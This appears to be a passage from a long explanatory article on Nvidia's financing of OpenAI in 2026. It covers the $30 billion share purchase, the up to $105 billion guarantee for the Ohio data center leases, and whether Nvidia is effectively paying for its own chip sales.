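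The worry about discipline was reasonable when the Journal reported it, and the evidence for it is stronger now. It is still not proven, because two flat months could be followed by another quarter like the third. The case for the worry about Anthropic is clearer, because Anthropic went from smaller than OpenAI to considerably larger within six months, and no plausible accounting adjustment reverses that.

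None of this shows what Huang thought. Results from late 2026 could not have influenced a conversation in 2025, and the reported worry could prove right even if Huang never had it. "Discipline" could have meant several things. Nvidia profits when OpenAI buys its chips, so Huang had little reason to object to heavy spending itself. He might have minded OpenAI's contracts with AMD, its work on its own chip, or the risk that it could not pay its suppliers. He might also have been criticizing OpenAI to get better terms. OpenAI's accounts are consistent with all of these explanations.

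## The $30 billion stake of February 2026

In February 2026 the plan turned into an ordinary purchase of shares. Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round, on terms that did not depend on how many gigawatts OpenAI built.

The new figure leaked a week before the companies confirmed it. On 20 February, eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported that the two companies had abandoned the unfinished $100 billion framework for a $30 billion equity investment. That was $10 billion more than Bloomberg's sources had expected at the start of the month.

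Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), published on 25 February, was worded more carefully. It said the company was still "finalizing" an agreement and did not promise to complete it. Huang said the same day that the companies were close to an agreement. "Finalizing" was more definite than November's "opportunity to invest", and it probably referred to the share purchase, because OpenAI announced that two days later.

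### Who put in the money

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new money) of $730 billion. Amazon was to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank were to invest $30 billion each. OpenAI expected financial investors to join later.

OpenAI closed the round on 31 March with $122 billion. More than twenty other investors joined, including BlackRock, Fidelity and Sequoia Capital, and individuals invested over $3 billion through banks (OpenAI, 2026). But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accounted for 90% of the total. Nvidia provided about a quarter, whereas in October 2024 it had probably provided 1.5% of a much smaller round.

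OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", meaning investors had promised the money but not necessarily paid it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Unless it met one of those conditions, OpenAI could count on at most $87 billion. OpenAI mentioned no condition on Nvidia's $30 billion in its announcements.

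OpenAI also agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026). OpenAI gave no such figure for its purchases from Nvidia.

The $30 billion stake seems to be Nvidia's largest investment ever, as Huang had told reporters in Taipei it probably would be. In all of fiscal 2026, the company invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

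### A stake of about 3.5%

At the post-money valuation of $852 billion, Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of OpenAI. Nvidia's earlier shares add very little. If it invested $100 million in 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, it got about 0.06% of the company, and later share sales have reduced that. The 3.5% will also shrink whenever OpenAI issues new shares to other investors or its staff.

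Waiting was expensive for Nvidia. At September's reported valuation of $500 billion, three purchases of $10 billion would have bought about 5.9% of OpenAI. If Nvidia had signed in the autumn and paid the first $10 billion immediately, the shares from that payment would have been worth up to $14.6 billion by February, assuming OpenAI issued no others in between.

The price was high relative to OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month when the round closed, so investors valued it at about 35 times its annualized revenue. That revenue has since doubled to roughly $50 billion, which makes the price look more reasonable, but OpenAI is still losing money. Nvidia told its shareholders that the startups it backs "may not become profitable in the near term, or at all".

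### How Nvidia paid

Nvidia did not pay the whole $30 billion at once. In the quarter from 26 January to 26 April, which covers both the announcement and the closing of the round, it recorded net additions of $17.9 billion to its shares in private companies. Even if all of that had gone to OpenAI, $12.1 billion would have remained unpaid.

The same accounts show $27 billion of further investment commitments, which Nvidia expected to pay by the end of fiscal 2027, in late January 2027. That total would normally include any unpaid part of the OpenAI investment. Nvidia described the commitments as "subject to certain contingencies" but did not specify the contingencies or name the companies involved.

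In the next quarter, which ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) added another $13.1 billion, bringing the half-year total to $31 billion. If that included the whole $30 billion OpenAI stake, only $1 billion was left for every other private company Nvidia invested in during those six months. Anthropic's February round included part of the money Nvidia had promised it, and Nvidia may have paid some of that in the same period. Nvidia therefore probably still owed OpenAI money at the end of July.

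Nvidia's commitments are also inconclusive. They fell only from $27 billion to $25 billion during the quarter, although Nvidia invested $13.1 billion. If most of that money went toward earlier commitments, Nvidia must have made roughly $11 billion of new ones. Of the $25 billion, $18 billion was due by late January 2027 and the rest over the following three fiscal years. Nvidia said the recipients included "AI model makers", which could include OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

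Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the investment notes in Nvidia's accounts give a payment schedule. Three instalments of $10 billion, one in each of Nvidia's first three fiscal quarters, would fit the figures, but so would many other schedules.

By the autumn, Nvidia had spent enough on stock to have finished paying for its OpenAI stake. It put $58.1 billion into other companies' stock in the first nine months of the fiscal year, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI reportedly held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, which also suggests that its investors had paid most of what they owed unconditionally. Neither figure shows whether or when Nvidia made its last payment.

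Nvidia could have paid OpenAI in full from a single quarter's cash flow. In the quarter to April, its operations brought in $50.3 billion, and it spent $19.3 billion buying back its own shares. Paying in stages may have suited both sides, since OpenAI did not need all the money in the spring.

### The stake compared with the letter

| | Letter of September 2025 | Stake of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
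| **Amount** | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion |
| **Trigger** | Reportedly $10 billion for each gigawatt | A funding round, with no construction target announced |
| **Valuation** | Reportedly $500 billion for the first $10 billion, and probably the going valuation after that | $730 billion before the new money |
| **Computing** | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | 5 gigawatts, announced at the same time |

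For OpenAI, the smaller deal was in some ways better. Under the letter, it would have had to install two or three gigawatts before it received $30 billion, depending on whether Nvidia paid its first instalment on signing. OpenAI's entire computing capacity in 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. The share purchase gave it money it could spend on salaries, research or another company's chips. But $30 billion would cover only about eight months of OpenAI's spending at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026, or three fifths of the cost of one gigawatt at Huang's figure of $50 billion.

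The deal capped Nvidia's possible loss but removed a safeguard. Under the letter, Nvidia could have watched OpenAI build each stage before paying for the next. If OpenAI had run into trouble after two gigawatts, Nvidia would not have owed the later payments.

Nvidia also took on a different price risk. Investors in a funding round normally agree on one price, even if they pay in instalments. If OpenAI's value fell by a fifth while Nvidia still owed $12 billion, Nvidia would pay that $12 billion for shares worth $9.6 billion. Under the letter, Nvidia would have paid the lower price if the later instalments followed the current valuation. The fixed price works in Nvidia's favor if OpenAI's value rises before the last payment.

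A fall in OpenAI's value might take some time to appear in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia records shares in private companies at the price it paid, and adjusts their value when those companies sell similar shares at a different price. It must also write the shares down if it judges that they have lost value. OpenAI has struggled to complete its $20 billion round. If it sold similar shares in that round for 10% less than Nvidia paid, Nvidia would have to reduce the value of its stake by about $3 billion.

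### What the five gigawatts are

OpenAI announced the computing in one sentence about its "use" of Nvidia's technology, which listed 3 gigawatts reserved for inference and 2 gigawatts for training, and mentioned Vera Rubin systems. The total is half the minimum in the September letter. Huang estimated that Nvidia earns $30 billion or more per gigawatt. At that rate, five gigawatts would bring in at least $150 billion in sales, five times Nvidia's investment.

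The sentence leaves out most of what Nvidia's shareholders would want to know, including the dates, who will own the systems and whether OpenAI has promised to pay for all of them. "Use" can include renting, and in the next sentence OpenAI mentioned the Nvidia systems it already used through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some of the five gigawatts could be capacity that those companies would have bought anyway. It is also unclear whether the inference and training systems are all Vera Rubin machines, or only the training systems.

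Three of the five gigawatts are for inference, and Reuters had reported a few weeks earlier that OpenAI was unhappy with the speed of inference on Nvidia's hardware. OpenAI called the three gigawatts "next generation inference compute". Nvidia had recently licensed the technology of Groq, whose fast inference chips OpenAI had reportedly wanted to buy, so it may have offered OpenAI hardware built on it. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not describe the hardware.

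OpenAI kept looking for suppliers besides Nvidia. In early February Katti wrote that OpenAI's entire fleet ran on Nvidia. In March the company called Nvidia "the foundation of our infrastructure" but wrote that it used Nvidia's GPUs for all of its training and only "the majority" of its inference. Either OpenAI had started using other chips within two months or one of the descriptions was imprecise.

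### "Might be the last"

On 4 March, Huang all but ruled out investing the full $100 billion and said the $30 billion might be Nvidia's last investment in OpenAI before OpenAI listed its shares. He gave the planned listing as the reason.

This explains part of what happened, because Nvidia had been buying its OpenAI shares in private funding rounds, which a company no longer holds once it lists. But a supplier can still invest in a listed company. Intel was already listed when Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of its shares, and in February Huang had told CNBC that Nvidia would like to take part in OpenAI's listing too.

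Huang's reason also fits the September plan poorly. The first of the ten gigawatts was not due until the second half of 2026, so the rest would have taken until at least 2027 and probably much longer. The negotiators had to allow for OpenAI going public before the plan ended, and they could have agreed that payments would continue after a listing. A more convincing explanation is that the companies could not agree on the larger deal, or no longer wanted it, and the listing gave Huang a polite way to say so, though he may well have believed the reason he gave.

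Later events further weakened his explanation. OpenAI stayed private and was still seeking money from private investors in the autumn, so Nvidia had longer to invest than a quick listing would have allowed. Nvidia's largest new promise to OpenAI that year was a guarantee.

### Where the listing stands

OpenAI said on 8 June that it had recently submitted a confidential S-1, the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public. It disclosed the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026).

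Three weeks later, OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. OpenAI had still not listed by early December 2026, and the flat revenue of October and November can't have made that valuation easier to get.

Amazon can hold back its $35 billion until OpenAI lists or reaches the milestone, which gives OpenAI a strong reason not to delay too long. The delay also matters to Nvidia, which has no easy way to sell its shares before a listing. Even afterwards it would probably have to wait, because newly listed companies usually bar earlier investors from selling for some months. In July Nvidia held $36.9 billion of listed shares under such restrictions. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, before counting any new shares, Nvidia's $30 billion stake would be worth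 about $35 billion.

### The first Vera Rubin gigawatt

The only dated promise in the September letter was that the first gigawatt would come online in the second half of 2026. OpenAI had probably not installed it by mid-November.

Nvidia started deliveries late enough to make the date difficult to meet. It reported on 17 November that its main Vera Rubin system, the NVL72, "has shipped". Production and shipments had begun to increase in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By Foxconn's estimate, the racks for one gigawatt cost about $32 billion, equal to 30% of Nvidia's data center revenue for that quarter. To meet the date, Nvidia would have had to send a very large share of its early output to one customer.

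Nvidia's earnings announcement gives no sign that it had finished a gigawatt of computing capacity for OpenAI. Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to the text in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Nvidia named OpenAI only as one of several companies building with its Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that go with the Rubin GPUs. Nvidia had every reason to mention a finished gigawatt, which would have impressed investors.

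OpenAI may already be using some of the new racks, since it rents computing from CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle. Those racks would count toward the five gigawatts announced in February, but not toward the gigawatt described in the letter, which was for OpenAI's own data centers. The companies have until 31 December to meet the original date for that gigawatt. The Ohio site won't provide it in time, because Nvidia expects the first phase there in fiscal 2029, which begins in late January 2028.

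If they had signed the September plan with payment on deployment, Nvidia would therefore probably have paid OpenAI nothing under it so far.

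## The guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data center

Huang was talking about shares when he said in March that the $30 billion stake might be Nvidia's last investment in OpenAI before a listing. In August 2026 Nvidia also supported OpenAI by guaranteeing up to $105 billion connected with a data center campus that OpenAI will lease in Ohio. Nvidia paid no cash when it signed the guarantee, but it could lose more than three times what it spent on the shares if OpenAI stops paying for the site.

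### The talks and the fall in Nvidia's shares

The Wall Street Journal reported in late July that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for the project. The July reports sent Nvidia's shares down about 4.5% during the day, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Nvidia had about 24.1 billion shares and had been buying them back that month at an average of $202, so the fall briefly cut its market value by roughly $220 billion.

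That is nearly as much as the guarantee. Investors were probably worried about demand. If one of the biggest users of Nvidia's chips could not get a data center without Nvidia's guarantee, some of Nvidia's future sales might depend on its willingness to take risks. Investors can hardly have expected Nvidia to pay almost the full guarantee, since that would happen only if OpenAI failed and nobody else wanted the site.

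The sum under discussion had come down by mid-August, and Nvidia announced a signed deal on 17 August. It disclosed the $105 billion cap in an 8-K that Kress signed the same day. The website The State of AI noted that Nvidia filed the 8-K under item 2.03, which companies use when they take on a significant financial obligation, including one that stays off their balance sheets. The website also noted that Huang's long public explanation of the deal left out the $105 billion figure.

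### The campus, its owner and its tenant

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is in Pike County, in southern Ohio, on federal and private land around a closed plant where the US government enriched uranium. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build and own the data center, and OpenAI will be the tenant.

The planned data center would supply 8 gigawatts to its computers (Nvidia, 2026), more than four times OpenAI's entire computing capacity in 2025. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation for it and spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid. Most of the power will come from gas. US officials say Japan is funding 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired plants under a 2025 trade deal (Axios, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, 2026).

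Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion some months earlier, so OpenAI owns part of its landlord, and Nvidia and SoftBank will each own shares in both SB Energy and OpenAI. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could lose money on both its OpenAI shares and the guarantee. Its SB Energy shares would be better protected, since the guarantee would replace some of SB Energy's lost income.

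SB Energy did not have all the construction money when Nvidia signed. Citing people with knowledge of the matter, Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that the financing was still undefined. SB Energy would first raise equity, perhaps from a stock market listing and from SoftBank, and then borrow through project loans and possibly bonds. The guarantee should make that borrowing much easier.

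The contract's opening clauses record that SB Energy, the landlord, agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* explains that lenders know how to value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, but find it hard to judge whether this tenant will still be paying, and Nvidia took over that risk.

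The lease runs for 20 years, according to Nvidia's announcement and quarterly report, its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), and Rooprai and Bautzer. Axios described a 10-year lease, but Nvidia's guarantee runs for up to 20 years from the start of each lease, which would make little sense if OpenAI were leaving after 10.

### What Nvidia agreed to guarantee

The guarantee covers 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts of IT capacity. SB Energy will build that part in nine phases, each with its own 20-year lease and its own guarantee, and the $105 billion cap applies to all nine together. Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more, essentially the rest of the site, and can decline without giving a reason.

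Nvidia has no exposure today because each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and Nvidia expects the remaining phases to follow by 2030. From then on, the amount at risk shrinks as OpenAI pays. The last guarantee could run until about 2050.

The total at risk may therefore never reach $105 billion. If the nine guarantees were equal, at about $11.7 billion each, started three months apart and shrank evenly over 20 years, the total would peak at about $100 billion, because the first eight would have shrunk a little by the time the ninth began. Nvidia left the real schedule out of the public copy of the contract, and it could differ from this example.

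A guarantee can also end early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating or gives SB Energy a guarantee from a bank with a strong one. Nvidia blacked out the rating required in each case. OpenAI is still unrated, so the first route is probably years away, and it would release Nvidia only once OpenAI had become a solid borrower and the guarantee was least needed.

SB Energy carries most of the construction risk. Nvidia's main payment, which covers a shortfall in value, applies only once a building is ready for service. But the contract also defines a termination payment for the period before then, with the details redacted, so Nvidia may owe something if a project fails early.

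In the 8-K, Nvidia described the $105 billion cap as a limit on its total payments under the initial commitment, but under the contract, certain running costs do not count toward the limit for an individual guarantee. Those costs are probably small compared with the cap, though the redactions make it impossible to be sure.

### Rent, or the value of the site?

Journalists described the guarantee in two ways. Axios wrote that Nvidia was guaranteeing lease and power payments, which sounds like a promise to pay OpenAI's rent whenever OpenAI doesn't. Rooprai and Bautzer wrote that Nvidia would cover any gap between an agreed minimum value and what the owner recovers from the site.

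The contract is titled "Form of Residual Value Guaranty", and the second description is closer to how it works. Nvidia becomes liable only if OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent, or still owes money after its time to catch up on missed payments has run out. SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use it.

SB Energy then notifies Nvidia, which has a fixed period to check the claim. Nvidia has to cover certain costs during that period, and before it ends Nvidia can choose one of five courses:

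- Take over the lease, either itself or through a company it names.
- Have SB Energy look for a new tenant.
- Have SB Energy put the site up for sale.
- Let the lease end.
- Wait for up to a year before choosing, while paying costs as they fall due.

If Nvidia takes over the lease, it becomes responsible for the rent but owes nothing for lost value. If SB Energy finds a new tenant or a buyer, Nvidia pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and the "guaranteed minimum value of a lease", according to the 8-K as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). After paying that and any outstanding costs, Nvidia has no further obligation for that building.

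The agreed value is that of the lease, not the buildings, which makes the two descriptions easier to reconcile. The contract calculates it from data center, power and transmission costs, so Nvidia had some basis for saying that it was supporting "defined portions of lease and power payments" together with a residual value. Nvidia might pay some of OpenAI's bills for a few months, but the main payment would be a single sum for the value the lease had lost.

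That is better for Nvidia than an ordinary rent guarantee, which could leave it making small payments every month for fifteen years. SB Energy must also draw on OpenAI's security deposit and any debt reserve before asking Nvidia for running costs. It must pursue the tenant's parent company and any insurance at the same time as it pursues Nvidia, and whatever it collects reduces Nvidia's limit.

### An invented default in year five

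Nvidia blacked out the formula for the shortfall, so the numbers in this example are invented. One of the nine buildings has a guaranteed minimum value of $12 billion when the lease begins. That minimum falls by $600 million for each year that OpenAI pays, reaching $9 billion at the end of year five.

OpenAI then stops paying and leaves. Nvidia asks SB Energy to find another tenant, which takes six months, and pays $400 million of costs in the meantime. The new tenant agrees to pay $700 million a year for 15 years. That adds up to $10.5 billion, but money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money today, so SB Energy and Nvidia have to convert the payments to a present value:

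Present value = annual rent × (1 − (1 + d)^−n) / d

Here d is the discount rate and n is the number of years. At a discount rate of 6%, the new lease is worth $6.8 billion. Nvidia pays the $2.2 billion shortfall, which brings its total bill to $2.6 billion.

At a discount rate of 8%, the same rent is worth only $6 billion, and the shortfall grows to $3 billion. The real contract sets a discount rate, presumably for a calculation like this one, but Nvidia blacked out the number.

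The result also depends on the market for data centers:

- If a new tenant signs a lease worth $9 billion or more, Nvidia pays only the $400 million of costs.
- If nobody will rent or buy the building at any price, Nvidia pays the full $9 billion as well as the costs.

If all nine buildings were at the same stage when OpenAI left, Nvidia would owe about $23 billion in the first case, with the new tenant paying lower rent and the 6% rate, and more than $80 billion if no tenant or buyer ever came. The second sum exceeds the $56.6 billion Nvidia held in cash and debt securities at the end of July, though its operations produced $74.4 billion in the preceding six months. Nvidia could probably raise the money unless its business had collapsed too.

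Nvidia argues that another customer could use the site because its systems are "versatile, fungible and broadly adopted". This is convincing if OpenAI fails because it loses to a competitor. Anthropic, which now sells more than OpenAI, might want the space. The argument is much less convincing if demand for AI falls generally, because SB Energy would be trying to fill nine large buildings while other landlords were also losing tenants. The new tenant would normally have to use Nvidia's systems too, which rules out a company that wants to use Google or AMD chips there.

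OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses. The promise is worth little if OpenAI is insolvent, and Nvidia would be repaid only after SB Energy. It is worth more if OpenAI is solvent but no longer wants the building. OpenAI could not easily leave Nvidia with the losses then, so it has a reason to keep paying or to find a replacement itself.

If OpenAI ended the lease in a way the lease allows, rather than defaulting, Nvidia's guarantee would also end, and SB Energy would bear the consequences.

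### Why the sum fell by $145 billion

Nvidia's final guarantee of up to $105 billion is nearly 60% below the earlier figure of $250 billion, but it also covers a smaller part of the campus. It works out at most to $24.7 billion for each of the 4.25 IT gigawatts covered.

The July figure of $250 billion probably covered all 8 IT gigawatts, or $31.3 billion a gigawatt. If it had covered only 4.25 gigawatts, it would have been $59 billion a gigawatt. That seems too high for a guarantee on the site alone, because Huang had put the cost of a whole data center, including the chips, at about $50 billion a gigawatt.

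On that assumption, the reduction splits into two parts:

- **Less capacity:** 3.75 fewer gigawatts at $31.3 billion each, or about $117 billion.
- **A lower sum per gigawatt:** $6.5 billion less for each of the remaining 4.25, or about $28 billion.

Covering less of the campus's capacity therefore accounts for about 81% of the fall. If the 3.75 gigawatts are instead valued at the final rate of $24.7 billion per gigawatt, that share is 64%, or $93 billion, and the lower rate accounts for the other $52 billion.

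This result depends on the capacity discussed in July. At 10 IT gigawatts, the original rate would have been $25 billion per gigawatt, almost the same as the final one, and capacity would explain nearly all of the difference between the July proposal and the final guarantee. The July proposal might also have included obligations that Nvidia later refused to cover, such as more of the rent.

Nvidia's option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts makes the retreat look even smaller. At the same rate, that would add about $93 billion and bring the total to roughly $198 billion. Investors who were relieved in August may see much of the July figure return. But because Nvidia did not guarantee the whole campus at once, it can see whether OpenAI pays for the first phases before deciding.

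Even the lower rate is high for a guarantee that excludes the computers. Epoch AI put the typical cost of everything except computing hardware at $14 billion a gigawatt. The difference probably reflects the cost of power, since SB Energy and SoftBank are building new generation and transmission for the campus instead of relying on an existing grid connection. Lease payments also have to cover the landlord's interest and profit over many years.

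### What Nvidia gets for the risk

In return for the guarantee, the covered buildings must use Nvidia's computing systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. This restriction, which lasts far longer than any single generation of chips, is valuable to Nvidia because OpenAI has been adding other chip suppliers.

Nvidia estimates that filling the 4.25 gigawatts once would take about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At its current gross margin of 75%, its gross profit would be $113 billion to $150 billion, more than the maximum it expects to pay under the guarantee. OpenAI could replace the systems several times during the lease.

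OpenAI, which is already burning cash quickly, still has to find the money for those systems, because the guarantee covers only the land, power and buildings. If OpenAI couldn't pay for the chips, the finished campus would bring Nvidia very little revenue, while the guarantee would remain in force.

Nvidia may help with that too. The contract has detailed provisions for equipment that Nvidia owns inside the buildings, including the right to enter and to repossess and sell the equipment. These provisions would be useful if Nvidia leased some of the systems to OpenAI, which the companies reportedly discussed in 2025. They don't prove that such a lease exists, since lawyers might include them as a precaution.

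In the Ohio announcement, Nvidia also put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" through 2030 at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, rising to about 16 if Nvidia extends its support in Ohio. The value would be roughly $600 billion. Rooprai and Bautzer matched that sum to the 16 gigawatts, which seems right because the resulting $37.5 billion a gigawatt fits Nvidia's estimate for Ohio.

Twelve gigawatts is more than the ten in the September 2025 letter, even though Nvidia never made the $100 billion investment. But the figures are not directly comparable, because the letter described new systems for OpenAI's own data centers, whereas the 12 gigawatts include existing commitments and may include systems that OpenAI rents from cloud companies. "Planned" is also vague. The Ohio leases are a firmer basis for expecting sales than the rest of the total.

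### How a guarantee differs from buying shares

In February Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI can spend the money as it likes. Nvidia can lose no more than the $30 billion, and it gains if OpenAI becomes more valuable.

The guarantee gives OpenAI access to a site that SB Energy would not otherwise have leased to it, but no money. OpenAI can use that help only in Ohio and almost only with Nvidia's systems. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could owe far more than it had paid for its OpenAI shares, yet the guarantee would earn Nvidia nothing beyond its chip sales even if OpenAI's value rose tenfold.

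Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of OpenAI failing once the campus is running, making its shares worthless and leaving Nvidia to pay 40% of the $105 billion. The expected loss would be $3 billion on the shares and a fairly similar $4.2 billion on the guarantee. But if OpenAI did fail, Nvidia would lose $30 billion on the shares and $42 billion on the guarantee at the same time. It would have paid for the shares years earlier, but it would have to pay out on the guarantee during the crisis.

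In one respect, the guarantee gives Nvidia more control than a shareholder with 3.5% of OpenAI could expect. Any change to OpenAI's lease or the site's power supply agreements requires Nvidia's consent. If OpenAI and SB Energy changed the terms without it, Nvidia would not be responsible for the new terms.

Nvidia's $30 billion of OpenAI shares count among the assets on its balance sheet, but it disclosed the Ohio guarantee, under which it could have to pay up to $105 billion, mainly in the notes to its accounts. This is normal for a promise that has not yet taken effect, but it makes the guarantee easier to miss than the shares.

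### Nvidia's other guarantees, and the position since August

Nvidia had already guaranteed data center leases for cloud companies that rent out its chips. At the end of July those guarantees covered up to $3.5 billion, almost exactly the same amount as in January. They shrink over five to seven years, and the cloud companies had set aside $712 million, about a fifth of the total, to cover part of any loss. The Ohio guarantee has a cap of $105 billion, 30 times the $3.5 billion, and the leases it covers last much longer.

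By 25 October, the most Nvidia could have to pay under all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, from $108.5 billion when it signed the Ohio deal. The part linked to OpenAI was still $105 billion, and Nvidia had made no payments under any of the guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The lack of payments is mildly reassuring about the smaller cloud companies, whose leases Nvidia was already backing, but it doesn't show how safe the Ohio guarantee is, because none of the leases it covers has begun.

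Nvidia's other guarantees therefore grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Kress, who was interim chief executive for part of November, said the company would remain selective about future financing. The $13 billion is still small for a company with quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia's biggest decision about guarantees is probably whether to use the Ohio option, which could add about seven times the $13 billion.

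## Whether Nvidia is paying for its own sales

By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia owned shares in OpenAI, had guaranteed OpenAI's Ohio leases and was backing many smaller customers. Critics say that Nvidia's money and credit let these companies buy chips they could not otherwise afford, and that Nvidia's reported sales therefore overstate what the people and businesses who use AI will pay for.

The charge that Nvidia is paying for its own sales holds only if its customers will never earn enough from their own users to pay for the chips. Helping customers buy is not enough to prove it. Carmakers lend to people who can't pay for a car upfront, and those sales are real because most borrowers repay the loans from their wages.

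Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein raised the worry that Nvidia was paying for its own sales as soon as the two companies announced their letter in September 2025. That November, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, went much further, writing on X that true end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all of the customers. Burry now calls Nvidia's investments overreaching (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, calls them a "flywheel", the idea being that more computing brings AI companies more users and revenue, which pay for more computing.

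### Ten billion dollars against the chip bill

Nvidia expects each generation of systems at the 4.25-gigawatt Ohio site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Adding Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything else gives a total of $49 billion to $61 billion per gigawatt, close to Nvidia's estimate for a whole data center.

The letter of intent reportedly offered OpenAI $10 billion per gigawatt. Set against the chip bill, that looks like this:

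| | At Nvidia's low estimate | At Nvidia's high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia systems for one gigawatt** | $35 billion | $47 billion |
| **Share that Nvidia's $10 billion would cover** | 28% | 21% |
| **Chip money from others, for one gigawatt** | $25 billion | $37 billion |
| **Chip money from others, for ten gigawatts** | $253 billion | $371 billion |

New Street Research, a stock analysis firm, similarly estimated in 2025 that each $10 billion from Nvidia would bring back about $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments.

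The simplest version of the charge is that Nvidia gives OpenAI money and OpenAI spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's investment could have paid for at most 28% of the chip sales under the letter. Lenders, landlords, other shareholders and OpenAI's own customers would have had to pay for the rest of the chips, as well as the buildings and the power.

But the percentage understates Nvidia's influence if the other investors would have stayed away without it. Suppose a bank lends OpenAI $25 billion for chips only because Nvidia has put in $10 billion. Nvidia's money has then caused the whole $35 billion order. Outsiders can't measure this effect, because it depends on what the bank would have done without Nvidia's investment.

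Nvidia's profit margin also gives critics a reason to be suspicious. At a gross margin of 75%, systems that sell for $35 billion cost Nvidia about $9 billion to make. After investing $10 billion in OpenAI, Nvidia would still be about $16 billion ahead, before tax and overheads, even if its shares became worthless. With margins like that, a supplier can profit by subsidizing an order that nobody would otherwise have placed. The investment would then have been, in effect, a 28% discount, and Nvidia's reported revenue would have been overstated by $10 billion for each gigawatt.

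If OpenAI's shares are worth what Nvidia paid, Nvidia is not giving OpenAI a hidden discount. Financial investors joined the same round, which is some evidence that the shares are worth that much, but they supplied only about a tenth of the money. The rest came from companies that have other business with OpenAI.

### Where OpenAI's money comes from

OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue and $45 billion of cash burn in 2026, so it would spend roughly $80 billion. Customers would provide about 44% of that money, and investors would provide the other 56%.

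Nvidia's share of those 56 cents depends on which investors' money OpenAI is spending. OpenAI's last completed round came to $87 billion, excluding the $35 billion that Amazon can hold back. Nvidia's $30 billion was 34% of that, and Amazon's unconditional $15 billion was 17%. If OpenAI draws on its investors in those proportions, each dollar it spends includes about 19 cents from Nvidia and 10 cents from Amazon, which also sells it computing.

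These figures are rough. Revenue differs slightly from cash received, and OpenAI had money left from earlier rounds, which would lower both shares. OpenAI also spends a good deal on salaries and other companies' chips, so less than 19 cents comes back to Nvidia.

Burry's claim that suppliers fund almost everything is therefore wrong about OpenAI, where it should be strongest. A milder version is still true, because OpenAI's users pay for less than half of what it spends. Investors provide the rest based on their expectations, and perhaps half of that money comes from two suppliers.

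### "OpenAI will pay the lease"

In its explanation of the Ohio deal, Nvidia itself raises the question of circular financing and answers, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." If all goes well, it will. But critics ask whether OpenAI could have gotten the lease without Nvidia, and SB Energy's insistence on the guarantee suggests that it could not.

The answer also leaves out the chips, which the guarantee does not cover. The first generation of systems in Ohio would cost three to four years of OpenAI's revenue at its current pace. The charge of circular financing will look weak if OpenAI's customers end up paying for those systems, or if lenders finance them without Nvidia's help. It will look much stronger if Nvidia has to lease them to OpenAI or buy more OpenAI shares.

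In response to Nvidia's point about finding another tenant, critics argue that AI companies may fail together because they sell similar products and rely on many of the same investors.

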